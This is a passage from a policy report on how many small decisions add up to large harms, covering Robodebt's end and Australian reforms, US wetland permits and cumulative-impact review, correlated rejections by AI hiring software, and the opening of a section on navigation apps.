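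Tribunal members understood the flaw in Robodebt, but they could change only the debt under appeal. The Ombudsman could examine all the debts but relied on the department to explain the flaw.

### How the scheme ended

One tribunal ruling did reach the policy department, Social Services, in mid-2018. The tribunal member had relied on an article by Carney, and the ruling and article together prompted the department to ask the law firm Clayton Utz for advice. The firm's draft advice of August 2018 concluded that the law did not allow averaging for this purpose. Nobody had the draft finalised or acted on it, and the scheme ran for another 15 months.

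The government would have found it harder to keep a loss in the Federal Court quiet. In the first case, Masterton, government lawyers advised in March 2019 that averaging could not establish the debt. The department recalculated the debt as zero, hoping to end the case without a ruling on the method. In September the Solicitor-General, who advises the government on its most important legal questions, confirmed that averaged tax data could not prove a debt without further evidence of a steady income. The government then settled the second case, Amato, and the court declared that averaged income information could not satisfy a decision-maker that a debt existed. On 19 November 2019, the minister announced that the government would stop raising debts based solely on averaging.

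On the same day, recipients started a class action, which put the claims of a whole group before one court, so the government could no longer end the dispute by cancelling one person's debt. In May 2020 the Solicitor-General advised that the government was bound to lose on the main claim, and the government announced that it would refund what it had collected through averaging and cancel the rest. The case settled for $112 million in 2021. The Royal Commission later obtained more than 958,000 documents, and many of those it made public had not been available to the claimants' lawyers.

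This new evidence about what officials had known led to a second settlement, which Beach approved on 23 June 2026. The government will pay up to $548.5 million more, of which $475 million is compensation and the rest covers legal and administrative costs. Claimants can choose a fixed payment of $1,000 or $1,750, or ask for an individual assessment, which may bring much more. The settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt materially contributed to the death. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the fixed payments run from October 2026 to March 2027, and payments after individual assessment should start in mid-2028. The government had expected the budget package that included Robodebt to save $1.7 billion over five years, most of it from Robodebt.

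### What Australia has changed

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions. It said that people affected should have a clear route to a review, agencies should explain their systems in plain language, and independent experts should be able to examine the rules and algorithms. It also recommended considering a body with the power to monitor and audit automated decision-making, including its fairness. Other recommendations covered how tribunal rulings are published and how they reach senior officials. The Australian Government accepted all 56 numbered recommendations, some of them only in principle.

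In 2024, Parliament replaced the Administrative Appeals Tribunal with the Administrative Review Tribunal, whose president must inform ministers and agencies of systemic problems that emerge from its cases. The president can refer an important issue to a senior panel, and other members must consider the panel's decision in similar cases. The tribunal must publish decisions that involve a significant conclusion of law, and can compel an agency to attend a hearing. The law also revived the Administrative Review Council, an expert body that can investigate systemic problems. The council had lost its funding in the 2015–16 budget, which also introduced Robodebt.

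Kyrou would like to think that, under these rules, the tribunal would have acted on Robodebt by March 2017. He acknowledges that a department could still avoid a decision by settling the case on terms favourable to the applicant, though the president could alert ministers and the council in the meantime. The process still depends on somebody noticing an error and appealing. Carney's *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (2026) tests the reforms on an imagined faulty system, starting with how citizens would discover that automation might have caused the error.

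Australia still has no general law on automated decisions in government. The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025) summarises a consultation that ended in January 2025, and work on a framework continued in 2026. Drafters of federal legislation now work from the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026), which requires express legal authority before a system makes administrative decisions. It lists "a large volume of inaccurate decisions made in a short period" among the risks. From 10 December 2026, organisations must also disclose in their privacy policies that they use software for significant decisions. The privacy regulator, the OAIC, discusses this duty in *Automated Decision-Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1)* (2026).

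In September 2026 Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill to fill the gap. Her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) describes it as Australia's first mandatory framework of this kind. According to The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt*, the bill would carry out both of the Royal Commission's recommendations on automation. Chaney (2026) reports that the government is unlikely to support the bill because it is developing its own safeguards.

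Meanwhile, automation has spread to other services. Since November 2025 a compulsory tool has classified how much support older people can receive, using data that human assessors collect. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that assessors cannot override the tool, that many people whose health had declined received a lower classification, and that the health department had received 834 requests for internal review. The Senate has passed a bill to make such tools support assessors' judgement rather than replace it, but the lower house had not passed it by July 2026. An override would help assessors correct individual cases, but the auditing body that could check how often the tool is wrong is still only a proposal.

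## Environmental permits and the combined damage of small approvals

Environmental regulators had to deal with the combined harm of many small decisions long before software made any of them. A landowner who fills a corner of a marsh to build a house does little damage, and an official who looks only at that house has no good reason to refuse. Nearly every such approval can be right on its own, unlike the debts raised by Robodebt, which were individually unlawful.

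### From a lost railway to lost marshes

Kahn (1966), in *The tyranny of small decisions*, used the end of passenger trains to Ithaca, New York, as an example. Most residents would have liked to keep the trains, but each traveller only chose how to make one trip at a time, and enough went by car, plane or bus that the service closed. Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) quotes Kahn's general argument that if a hundred consumers each choose x, the combined market decision is a hundred times as large, but those consumers would not necessarily have voted for it. Kahn also noticed that a business adds up in advance what many customers will do, while each customer thinks about one purchase.

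The environmental scientist William Odum applied the idea to nature in *Environmental Degradation and the Tyranny of Small Decisions* (1982). He pointed out that almost half the coastal marshes of Connecticut and Massachusetts were destroyed between 1950 and 1970, although nobody had planned it. Owners converted hundreds of small tracts, and nobody kept a total of the losses, whereas the railway company in Ithaca had at least counted its tickets. Odum thought the public would probably have chosen to keep the marshes if anyone had asked. The Florida Everglades were damaged in the same way, by wells for Miami, canals and roads added one at a time.

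Odum wanted higher levels of government to set limits on the small decisions below them, but did not expect much to come of it. Agencies got caught up in their own procedures and left the choice to lower levels by default, and politicians found it easier to decide about one tract of land than to adopt a plan for a region.

### What became of the 1978 definition

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), signed in 1970, requires US federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects before approving them. In 1978 the White House Council on Environmental Quality issued rules for these studies that defined "cumulative impact" as the effect of a project added to the effects of all other past, present and reasonably foreseeable actions, whoever undertook them. Such an impact could result from "individually minor but collectively significant" actions. Before approving a new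 road, an agency therefore had to consider existing roads and those that other builders were planning.

The first Trump administration deleted the definition in 2020. The Council argued that agencies had read it so broadly that they wrote very long documents about remote effects. This argument has some merit, because the definition sets no limit in space or time, and an agency that fears a lawsuit will add pages. The Biden administration restored the term in 2022.

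The second removal went much further and had a different justification. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) explains that the 1978 rules rested on an order by President Carter, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The Council concluded that it could not bind other agencies without the order, so it removed all its NEPA rules that April and made the removal final in January 2026. Each agency now follows its own procedures, and according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Environmental Justice Tracker*, several have replaced binding rules with guidance. In February 2026 the Interior Department, which manages much of the country's public land, rescinded over 80% of its NEPA regulations. The Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *DOI Announces Major Rescission of NEPA Regulations* notes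 that the rescinded rules included the requirement to analyse cumulative impacts.

Between these two steps, in May 2025, the Supreme Court decided *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry oil out of Utah, and a lower court had faulted it for saying too little about the extra drilling and refining that would follow. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that the board did not have to analyse separate projects it does not regulate, and that judges should defer to an agency's reasonable choice of what to study. Although the case concerned knock-on effects rather than the combined effects of many small projects, the deference covers both. An agency that now leaves the neighbouring roads out of its study is much less likely to lose in court.

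Even at its strongest, the 1978 definition only required an agency to describe cumulative effects. Because NEPA prescribes only a procedure, an agency could report severe cumulative damage and still approve the project. For filling wetlands, however, Congress had already made approval conditional on a limit to cumulative damage.

### How a general permit limits the total

Under the Clean Water Act, anyone who wants to put soil or rock into a protected river, stream or wetland needs a permit from the Army Corps of Engineers. An individual permit took 253 days on average in fiscal year 2024. Section 404(e), which Congress added in 1977, lets the Corps approve a whole category of work in advance with a general permit. The activities must be similar in nature and have only minimal adverse effects, both separately and cumulatively. A general permit lasts at most five years, and the Corps has to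 make these findings again to renew it.

General permits that apply across the country are called nationwide permits. The Army Corps of Engineers' *Reissuance and Modification of Nationwide Permits* (2026) contains 57 of them, in force from March 2026 to March 2031, covering projects from mooring buoys to oil pipelines. The permit for commercial buildings now lists data centres, including those for artificial intelligence, as examples.

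The Corps tries to keep the effects minimal in four ways:

1. Many of the permits cap the loss of water or wetland at half an acre (about 2,000 square metres) per project. A larger project needs an individual permit.
2. Where a permit has an acreage threshold for notification, it is one-tenth of an acre. Above it, the builder must notify the local Corps district before starting. If the district does not answer within 45 days of receiving a complete notice, the builder may usually go ahead, though not if the work might affect endangered species or historic sites.
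3. A builder who has to give notice and destroys more than a tenth of an acre of wetland must normally restore or create at least as much elsewhere, or pay somebody to do so. For stream beds the threshold is three-hundredths of an acre. The district can waive this in writing.
4. The Corps' eight regional divisions can add stricter conditions or suspend a permit in their area. According to Wetland Studies and Solutions (2026), a consultancy, the permit for commercial buildings is suspended in Virginia and Maryland, where state general permits take its place.

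The first three work on one project at a time. The table shows how they apply to three ways of losing 45 acres of wetland, assuming a permit with the half-acre cap, the usual notification threshold and no regional conditions.

| Projects | Wetland lost per project | Does the Corps hear of it first? | Replacement normally required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.09 acres | No | None |
| 90 | 0.5 acres | Yes | 45 acres |
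| 1 | 45 acres | Yes, through an individual permit | Decided case by case |

The 500 smallest projects together do as much damage as the single large one. Only the fourth safeguard could stop them, but a division engineer would first have to know about them, and the Corps may never learn of them.

The Army Corps of Engineers can reasonably defend its thresholds on the grounds that builders have a strong reason to shrink their projects to qualify for a permit that arrives in 55 days rather than 253. The Corps reports that 74% of the fills it verified under nationwide permits in fiscal year 2023 were smaller than a tenth of an acre. Some of those builders surely did shrink their plans, but others may have had small projects to begin with, and the percentage does not distinguish between the two groups.

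### How the Corps counts the total

The Corps assesses cumulative effects at three levels. Its headquarters estimates how often builders will use each permit over five years, how many acres they will affect and how many they will replace, and compares the result with the condition of the nation's waters. Each district then makes similar estimates for its state or area, and the division engineer certifies that the total effects there will be minimal. When a district receives notice of a project, the district engineer adds a brief statement that the project will not make the cumulative effects more than minimal.

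Most uses never reach the third level. The Corps expects about 21,657 notices a year and another 31,719 uses without notice, so it hears of roughly four projects in ten. When commenters asked it to require notice for every project, it replied that section 404(e) "does not mandate that the Corps track all NWP [nationwide permit] activities". The legality of the permits therefore depends on a forecast total, and for most uses nobody later replaces the forecast with a count.

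The Corps also doesn't compare its forecast with a fixed limit. District staff are supposed to step in when they believe that use of a permit is close to causing more than minimal effects, but the Corps doesn't say how many acres that would take. It also counts losses under earlier versions of a permit as part of the existing environment when it judges new ones. Suppose a permit allows the loss of 1% of a watershed's remaining wetlands in each five-year term. Each term's loss looks minimal, but after ten terms almost 10% of the wetlands are gone.

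The choice of area matters just as much. In July 2026 the Alabama Rivers Alliance (2026) and four other conservation groups sued over Nationwide Permit 12, which covers oil and gas pipelines. They cite the Corps' estimate that pipelines will cross about 18,500 rivers, streams and wetlands under the permit by 2031 and affect around 7,500 acres. The lower 48 states had nearly 108 million acres of wetlands in 2004, so the pipelines would affect about 0.007% of that area. The affected share of one small river that several pipelines cross could be thousands of times larger. The groups argue that the Corps made the effects look minimal by weighing them against all other human activity, and that it deferred the real analysis to district engineers. The 7,500 acres include temporary damage, and the court has not yet ruled.

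The same lawsuit concerns endangered species, whose protection the Corps assesses almost entirely project by project. The Corps maintains that issuing the permits has "no effect" on any listed species, because no project that may affect one can proceed until the Corps has consulted the wildlife agencies about that project. Even if every check worked perfectly, this approach would cover only the harm from each project, and not the combined harm to a mussel that can survive any one pipeline crossing but not thirty. The Alabama Rivers Alliance says that at least two courts have told the Corps to consult on the aggregate effects.

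One commenter proposed that the Corps audit a sample of permit uses every year and publish the results. The Corps answered that builders who receive a verification letter must certify that they complied, and that districts inspect a proportion of permitted projects. A random-sample audit would be harder here than at Cigna, because 31,719 projects appear on no list and an auditor cannot sample them at random.

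### Whether the total stayed small

The clearest failure was Nationwide Permit 26. The Corps first issued it in 1977 for fills in headwaters and isolated wetlands, whatever the purpose of the work, and for years it allowed losses of up to ten acres per project. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nationwide Permits for Wetlands Projects*, environmental groups blamed it for heavy losses. The Corps narrowed it in 1996 and replaced it in 2000 with permits for specific activities, most with a maximum of half an acre (Army Corps of Engineers, 2000). The test in section 404(e) thus took 23 years to lead to these tighter limits.

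Poor records probably contributed to the delay. In 1996 the Environmental Working Group, a campaign organisation, obtained the Corps' data and found at least 136,908 uses of nationwide permits in 27 of the 38 districts since 1988, some recorded without a usable acreage. *Wetlands*, a 1988 report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, had suggested that Congress set clearer criteria for when officials must consider the cumulative impact of permits. In 1993 the GAO's *Wetlands Protection* reported that the Corps and the Environmental Protection Agency were still developing guidelines for assessing that impact.

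Courts have enforced the test at least once. In 2019 a federal judge in Seattle found that the Corps had not justified its conclusion that shellfish farms under Nationwide Permit 48 had minimal cumulative effects in Washington State. The Corps had compared the farms' effects with the much greater damage from other activities. The judge struck down the permit there, and an appeals court upheld the ruling in 2021. The 2026 version excludes Washington's marine waters, so shellfish farmers there now need individual permits. The plaintiffs in the pipeline lawsuit make a similar argument about the comparison with other human activity.

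The best national measurement comes from another agency, the US Fish and Wildlife Service, which compares aerial images of about 5,000 randomly chosen plots of four square miles each. Because the survey samples the land itself, missing permit files don't affect the results. The Service reported in 2024 that the lower 48 states had lost a net 221,000 acres of wetlands between 2009 and 2019, and that the rate of loss had risen by half. Marshes, swamps and other vegetated wetlands shrank by 670,000 acres, and new ponds made up for part of that. In an earlier survey, covering the years up to 2004, new ponds had turned a loss into a net gain.

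These figures show that the country is losing wetlands overall, but not how much of the loss is due to general permits. Some farming and forestry needs no permit, and a 2023 Supreme Court ruling removed many wetlands from the Clean Water Act's protection. The Fish and Wildlife Service has the better estimate of the national total, but it cannot change a Corps permit.

### AI in environmental reviews

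Federal agencies have begun to use AI to speed up permits and reviews. Bloomberg Government's *White House Deploys AI to Speed Environmental Permitting* (2026) reports that the administration is spending $14 million on these AI tools at three agencies. The tools deliberately leave out much of current AI's reasoning ability. Emily Domenech, who directs the federal council that coordinates permits for large projects, still expects them to cut waiting times sharply and reduce human error.

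Other projects use AI to write environmental reviews. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (2026), a government research centre, worked with OpenAI to test whether AI coding agents could draft sections of environmental impact statements, the long reports that NEPA requires for projects with significant effects. They created a benchmark for this, DraftNEPABench, as part of the laboratory's PermitAI programme.

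An official still signs the final document, which is a record of decision for a large project and a finding of no significant impact for a smaller one. The Interior Department has ordered wider use of AI on condition that a human stays in the loop, according to the law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *Using AI in NEPA Analysis and Permitting*. The firm warns businesses that AI may introduce errors into the documents behind a decision, which opponents may use in court. The Northern Alaska Environmental Center, a campaign group, wants agencies to disclose when they use AI and to keep experts responsible for legal and scientific judgements. These safeguards apply to one review at a time. Under the nationwide permits, an official may not sign anything, because a builder can proceed if the agency does not respond within 45 days and, below the threshold, need not notify anyone.

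Faster reviews could increase the combined damage even if every draft is accurate, because the months that an individual permit takes discourage some projects. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Pushes AI Tools To Speed Federal Permitting* (2026) reports that the administration is also making more use of categorical exclusions, which exempt whole types of project from detailed review. Under the 1978 rules, an agency could exclude only actions without a significant effect "individually or cumulatively". The definition that Congress enacted in 2023 requires only that the type of action normally has no significant effect. Software that matches projects to exclusions more quickly would therefore apply a test that no longer includes cumulative effects.

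Agencies promote the new tools for speed and accuracy, not for adding up the agencies' approvals. The Corps does have a database, ORM, that helps with totals. It records individual permits and verified uses of general permits, and staff use it for their cumulative analysis, but it can't include projects that nobody reported. When commenters asked the Corps to publish its cumulative impacts tool, it referred them to its published estimates and to freedom-of-information requests.

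AI could help agencies assess cumulative damage. Their cumulative analyses have often been weak because the relevant facts are scattered across thousands of old documents from different offices. The PermitAI team has collected many past reviews in searchable form. A system that extracted each approved project's location and acreage could give officials a running total of acreage for every watershed, and satellite images could reveal some unreported work. An official would still have to decide how much loss is too much.

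### The duty in EU law

European law still requires authorities to consider cumulative effects. Under the directive on environmental impact assessment, they must take account of existing and approved projects when they decide whether a new one needs an assessment. In 1999 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against Ireland for exempting peat extraction and other land uses below certain sizes. These exemptions could let many small projects collectively escape assessment, which is the same problem as with the 500 small fills.

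The Habitats Directive restricts approval as well as requiring assessment. If a project may significantly affect a protected nature site, alone or in combination with other projects, authorities may approve it only once they are certain that it will not harm the site's integrity, unless it serves an overriding public interest and has no alternative. This rule is closer to section 404(e) than to NEPA, and stricter than either. The EU has since required very large online platforms to assess the overall risks of their services, but without a comparable bar on approval.

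The Netherlands built software to apply the rule to nitrogen, which escapes from farms, traffic and building sites and damages heaths and bogs. From 2015 a calculator called AERIUS worked out how much each project would deposit on each protected site, and a register tracked how much room was left. Very small deposits needed no permit. The government had created that room partly by counting on nitrogen reductions and nature restoration that had not yet happened. In May 2019 the country's highest administrative court ruled that these expected benefits were not certain enough and struck down the scheme. The ruling held up some 18,000 building and infrastructure projects, most of which would have added very little nitrogen on their own.

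## Hiring software used by many employers

The same people can be rejected repeatedly when many employers screen job applications with the same or very similar software, a situation researchers call algorithmic monoculture. In the Dutch nitrogen case, small deposits from thousands of projects similarly accumulated on the same heaths. More than 90% of US employers use algorithms to screen or rank applicants, according to *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026). By May 2023, over 60% of the Fortune 100, the largest US companies by revenue, used algorithms from a single vendor, HireVue.

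### How software drops an application

Screening software scores job applications, then ranks them or applies a cutoff. Bommasani and colleagues obtained unusually detailed data from the vendor pymetrics, whose applicants play 12 or 16 online games that measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each job, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees from those of random players. The model gives each new applicant a score between 0 and 1, and pymetrics recommends those who score above 0.5.

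On average, 42% of applications fell below the cutoff. Each position drew about 2,400 applications, too many to read by hand, so employers typically rejected anyone the software had not recommended.

Reviewing hiring decisions one at a time can reveal applicants the software overrated but not good applicants it rejected, since recruiters interview only the applicants it recommends. Appeals do little to catch these mistaken rejections, because rejected applicants seldom learn whether software or a person turned them down.

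### The same mistake at ten employers

Suppose one million qualified people each apply to the same ten employers, and each employer's software wrongly rejects 10% of them. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject a given person is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If the employers share one model and one set of criteria, all ten reject the same 10% of qualified people. The table also shows a market in which two vendors with independent errors serve five employers each.

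| Software at the ten employers | Wrong rejections in total | People with at least one | People whom all ten reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten independent models | 1,000,000 | about 651,000 | 0 |
| Two models, five employers each | 1,000,000 | 190,000 | 10,000 |
| One shared model | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |

An auditor who examined one employer at a time would find a 10% error rate in all three markets. With independent models, people affected by errors lose an average of 1.5 chances out of ten, but with a shared model they lose all ten. Under the effective-number formula for correlated decisions, ten employers using the same model count as one independent decision-maker.

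Most real markets lie somewhere between these cases, since vendors often adapt a model to each client.

### Why a more accurate tool can lower the quality of hiring

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that employers who buy screening software to hire better people can end up hiring worse ones, even if the software is more accurate than each employer's own recruiters. In their model, two employers each hire one person from the same pool, choosing in random order and taking the highest-ranked candidate still available. Each employer can use its own recruiters, whose errors are independent of the other employer's, or software that makes fewer errors but gives both employers the same ranking.

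The next table shows an example with three candidates, worth 200, 100 and 0 to either employer. Each cell gives the average value of the person an employer hires. The recruiters' and the software's rankings both follow the Mallows model, in which each pair of candidates in the wrong order multiplies a ranking's probability by a fixed factor below 1. The factor is 0.5 for the recruiters and 0.46 for the software, so the recruiters put the best candidate first 57% of the time and the software does so 60% of the time.

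| The employer uses | Rival uses its own recruiters | Rival uses the software |
|---|---|---|
| Its own recruiters | 124.1 | 122.9 |
| The software | 127.7 | 123.6 |

Each employer gains by using the software, whatever its rival does. Both therefore adopt it and get 123.6 each, though they would have got 124.1 each if both had used their own recruiters.

The proof starts with software that is as accurate as the recruiters. An employer hiring after a rival that used the software would then do better with its own recruiters. If the recruiters' first choice is still available, that candidate is on average better than the software's second choice, and if not, the two second choices are equally good on average. But if the software is nearly perfect, the second employer would do better with the software. So at some level of accuracy above the recruiters' but short of perfect, an employer whose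 rival uses the software would do equally well with either method.

At that level of accuracy, an employer whose rival uses the software does equally well with the software or with recruiters. But an employer with recruiters does better if its rival uses recruiters too, because a less accurate rival more often leaves the best candidate available. Both employers would therefore be better off if both used recruiters. If the software becomes slightly more accurate, each employer prefers it, but the average hire is still worse than when both used recruiters.

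The loss in the example is less than half a percent, and later work suggests that such losses are limited. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a tight bound on the loss in a similar market and finds no grave risk to overall welfare. According to *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), employers can do much better if they act strategically on a shared ranking instead of simply following it. Raghavan himself has since defended monoculture against several objections. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) simulated a shared algorithm that averages the estimates of many separate ones, and it chose better candidates than the separate algorithms did. However, they doubt that it would be practical to build.

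### How often the same people lose out

The quality of hires doesn't show how rejections fall on individuals. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, introduced a measure for this, which they call outcome homogenization. It divides the share of people whom every decision-maker rejects by the share one would expect if the decisions were independent:

H = (share whom all k employers reject) / (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_k)

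Here p₁ to p_k are the employers' rejection rates. A value of 1 means uniform rejection is no more common than it would be by chance. Two employers that use the same model and each reject 10% of applicants have H = 0.1/0.01 = 10. For ten such employers H is a billion, so the measure is only useful for comparing markets with similar numbers of employers and similar rejection rates.

Their experiments used public data on credit, income and other subjects, not hiring. Models trained on the same records usually failed the same people more often than models trained on different records from the same source, although the two groups' error rates were nearly identical. Sharing a large pre-trained model had mixed effects, and in a test with photographs, the models that did not share one failed more uniformly. Knowing that two employers use related software is therefore not enough to predict how often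 they will reject the same people.

The pymetrics data, which cover 3.4 million applicants and 156 employers, provide the first large measurement from real hiring. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% were not recommended for any of them. If each application had independently faced the average 42% risk of rejection, the figure would have been about one in 6,000. This comparison is rough because people who apply ten times may choose harder jobs, but the researchers also found that applicants were rejected from every position more often than chance would produce. Only 42 of the models served more than one company, so most of the overlap must have another source. One possible source is the game results, which pymetrics stored and reused for 330 days.

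Bommasani and colleagues also ran every applicant through every pymetrics model, and each applicant would have passed at least one. However, applicants would have needed to apply to 25 positions to bring the risk of being rejected from all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

Language models could make it more common for an applicant to be rejected by every employer, even if the employers use different models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random guessing would produce 33%. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

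The same researchers had 20 models rate résumés, then simulated employers that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 employers ranked people at random, 0.3% would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. The researchers acknowledge that some of these applicants may have been poor matches. If all 20 employers used a single model, the same quarter would get every interview and the other 75% would get none.

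In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) had ten open models choose between pairs of candidates for white-collar jobs, before and after post-training, the stage that teaches a raw language model to follow instructions. The share of candidates rejected by at least nine of the ten models rose from 5.6% to 17.3%, mainly because the models agreed more as they got better at judging qualifications. But after post-training, the share was 20.1% for older candidates and 14.5% for younger ones. The models saw brief profiles rather than full résumés, and commercial hiring products may behave differently.

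### When an arbitrary rejection becomes a wrong

If a hiring manager interviews only people who wear purple shoelaces, many good candidates will miss out for an arbitrary reason. Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argued in 2022 that this alone doesn't wrong them. An employer that ignores good candidates mainly harms itself, and applicants have no general right to have employers pursue their own interests competently. Discrimination by race or sex does wrong applicants, but not because it is arbitrary.

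Creel and Hellman judge an arbitrary hiring rule differently when it governs much of a labour market. A person who fails it then loses access to many jobs at once, and that exclusion can't be justified if the rule is arbitrary. Even a sensible rule may not be enough to justify the exclusion if it is wide enough. They also point out that software can pass every test of fairness between groups and still misjudge the same individuals wherever it is used.

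Hedden and Raghavan reply that if the number of jobs is fixed, a shared algorithm leaves as many people without jobs as separate algorithms would. In the example with ten employers, other applicants get the jobs that the 100,000 people lose. Kim and colleagues found that a shared model can even help applicants in such a market. Those who found work got jobs they liked better, and people with time to send 30 applications had a smaller advantage over people who sent one.

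This is a good answer to the fear that monoculture raises unemployment, but Creel and Hellman are concerned about the people who are rejected every time. Hedden and Raghavan expect any decent algorithm to change its ranking as candidates gain experience, and they doubt that separate algorithms would change who gets rejected any faster. In practice, scores can be slow to change. Under the pymetrics system, one bad afternoon of games could count against an applicant for 330 days.

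Human recruiters share biases too. They tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate people with foreign accents, as Hedden and Raghavan note. But these biases vary between companies. The economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent 83,000 made-up applications to 108 large US companies and found that about a fifth of the companies accounted for nearly half of the racial discrimination. When Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed the data, they assumed that employers decided independently and predicted very accurately how often applicants were rejected by every employer they applied to. Made-up applications may differ less in quality than real ones, which would make employers' decisions look more independent than they are.

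### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, submitted more than 100 applications through Workday, a large supplier of hiring software, and was rejected every time. According to Financial Express' *‘Job application rejected at 1:30 AM’*, the hour of one rejection made him suspect that no person had read his application. He sued Workday in February 2023. His main claim is disparate impact, meaning that a practice produces unequal results for a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it.

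In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case continue on the theory that Workday may act as the employers' agent. Suing Workday matters for oversight of the cumulative effect because each employer made only a few of the rejections, and Workday is the one company connected to all of them. In May 2025 Lin provisionally let other applicants join the age claim. People who had applied through Workday since September 2020 when aged 40 or over were invited, according to Winston Cooks' *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software* (2026), and more than 15,000 joined.

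The plaintiffs now also want to represent everyone affected because of their race, sex, age or disability. They argue that individual lawsuits would be too expensive and complex, according to *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class* (Hoff, 2026). On 10 November 2026 Workday opposed the request and also asked Lin to break up the age group. Workday called itself a software vendor that had made none of the decisions, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). It also said two different companies had built the three disputed features, and each of its more than 11,500 customers decides whether and how to use them. The hearing is set for 9 March 2027, and no court has yet decided whether the software discriminates.

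Much of the dispute is about whether the rejections are correlated. According to lawyers on Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, the plaintiffs say that Workday applied common screening logic across employers, so one trial could settle the question for everybody. If customers' settings matter as much as Workday says, there may be no common effect for a single trial to decide. Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI scored the people who joined the case. Some of Cigna's patients failed to overcome the same obstacle.

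Even if Mobley wins, his case would address only part of the problem that Creel and Hellman describe. Disparate impact law protects groups, so someone whom a shared model misjudges for reasons unrelated to race, sex, age or disability has no claim under it.

### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021, in force since July 2023, is meant to detect discrimination before anyone sues. An employer that uses automated tools to make or substantially assist hiring decisions must commission an independent audit every year, publish a summary and notify applicants. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group by dividing its selection rate by the highest rate of any group. Under a federal guideline, a ratio below four-fifths is a warning sign. The city's law covers sex, race and ethnicity but not age, the trait with the most consistent bias in Bone and colleagues'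 tests. It also doesn't require an employer to stop using a tool with poor audit results.

Few employers seem to have complied. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers in a study published in 2024 and found audit reports from 18. The others may not have broken the law, because employers decide for themselves whether it covers their software. An audit by the state comptroller in December 2025 found the city's enforcement ineffective. City officials had found one violation among 32 companies, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies. The maximum penalty is $1,500 per violation per day (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*), but it can hardly deter employers if the city finds so few violations.

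Even if every employer complied, the audits would not measure the cumulative effect on each applicant, because they compare groups within a set of applications and don't follow one person from employer to employer. The city's rules let auditors combine data from several employers, but this still doesn't track individuals, and it can hide discrimination in particular jobs. Across all pymetrics applications, the software recommended 52.5% of Black and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes the four-fifths test. When the researchers examined each position separately, about 11% showed adverse impact against Black applicants, and those positions received 26% of all applications from Black applicants.

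### Measuring rejection across employers

A vendor can count uniform rejections among its own clients because it can recognise an applicant who applies to several of them. Bommasani and colleagues could count them only because pymetrics gave them data, under an agreement that gave the company no veto over the research. Their access ended in December 2025. They want lawmakers to create regular ways for independent researchers to obtain such data.

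Linking applicants across vendors is harder, partly for privacy reasons. Bone and colleagues propose that regulators run standardised audits to measure how much different companies' biases overlap. A regulator could do this without personal data by running the same test applications through every tool, with each employer's actual settings, and counting how many are rejected every time. The auditor would need to see only the decisions, not the code. Such counts will still be needed as individual tools improve, because *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023), which examined deployed systems in several fields, found that shared failures mostly persisted as the models improved.

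Creel and Hellman would break up dominant vendors and add some randomness to decisions. If each of the ten employers with a shared model had a recruiter read a random tenth of the applications it rejected, the chance that none of them would read a particular person's application would be 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. About 65,000 of the 100,000 excluded people would therefore have an application read by a recruiter at least once. For an average pymetrics position, the recruiter would read about 100 extra applications. These applications would also provide a random sample for auditing the software's rejections. If a tenth of the rejected applicants were qualified, a combined sample of 1,000 applications from the ten employers would be enough to estimate that share to within about two percentage points.

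Employers have little reason to start on their own, because each would pay for the extra reading while many of the good applicants it found would take jobs with its competitors.

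## Navigation apps and their effect on towns and emissions

Drivers on a congested road face much the same problem as employers who share hiring software. A driver who takes a slower route to relieve the congestion loses time, while other people get the time saved. Navigation apps such as Google Maps and Waze mostly recommend the route that is best for the person asking, so few users ever take the slower one for the benefit of others.

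### How a new road can slow everyone down

The mathematician Dietrich Braess showed in 1968 that adding a road to a network can make every journey longer. Suppose 4,000 drivers travel to a city each morning by one of two routes. Each route has a wide road that always takes 45 minutes and a narrow road that takes one minute for every 100 cars on it. The narrow road comes first on the northern route and last on the southern route. With 2,000 drivers on each route, everyone's trip takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

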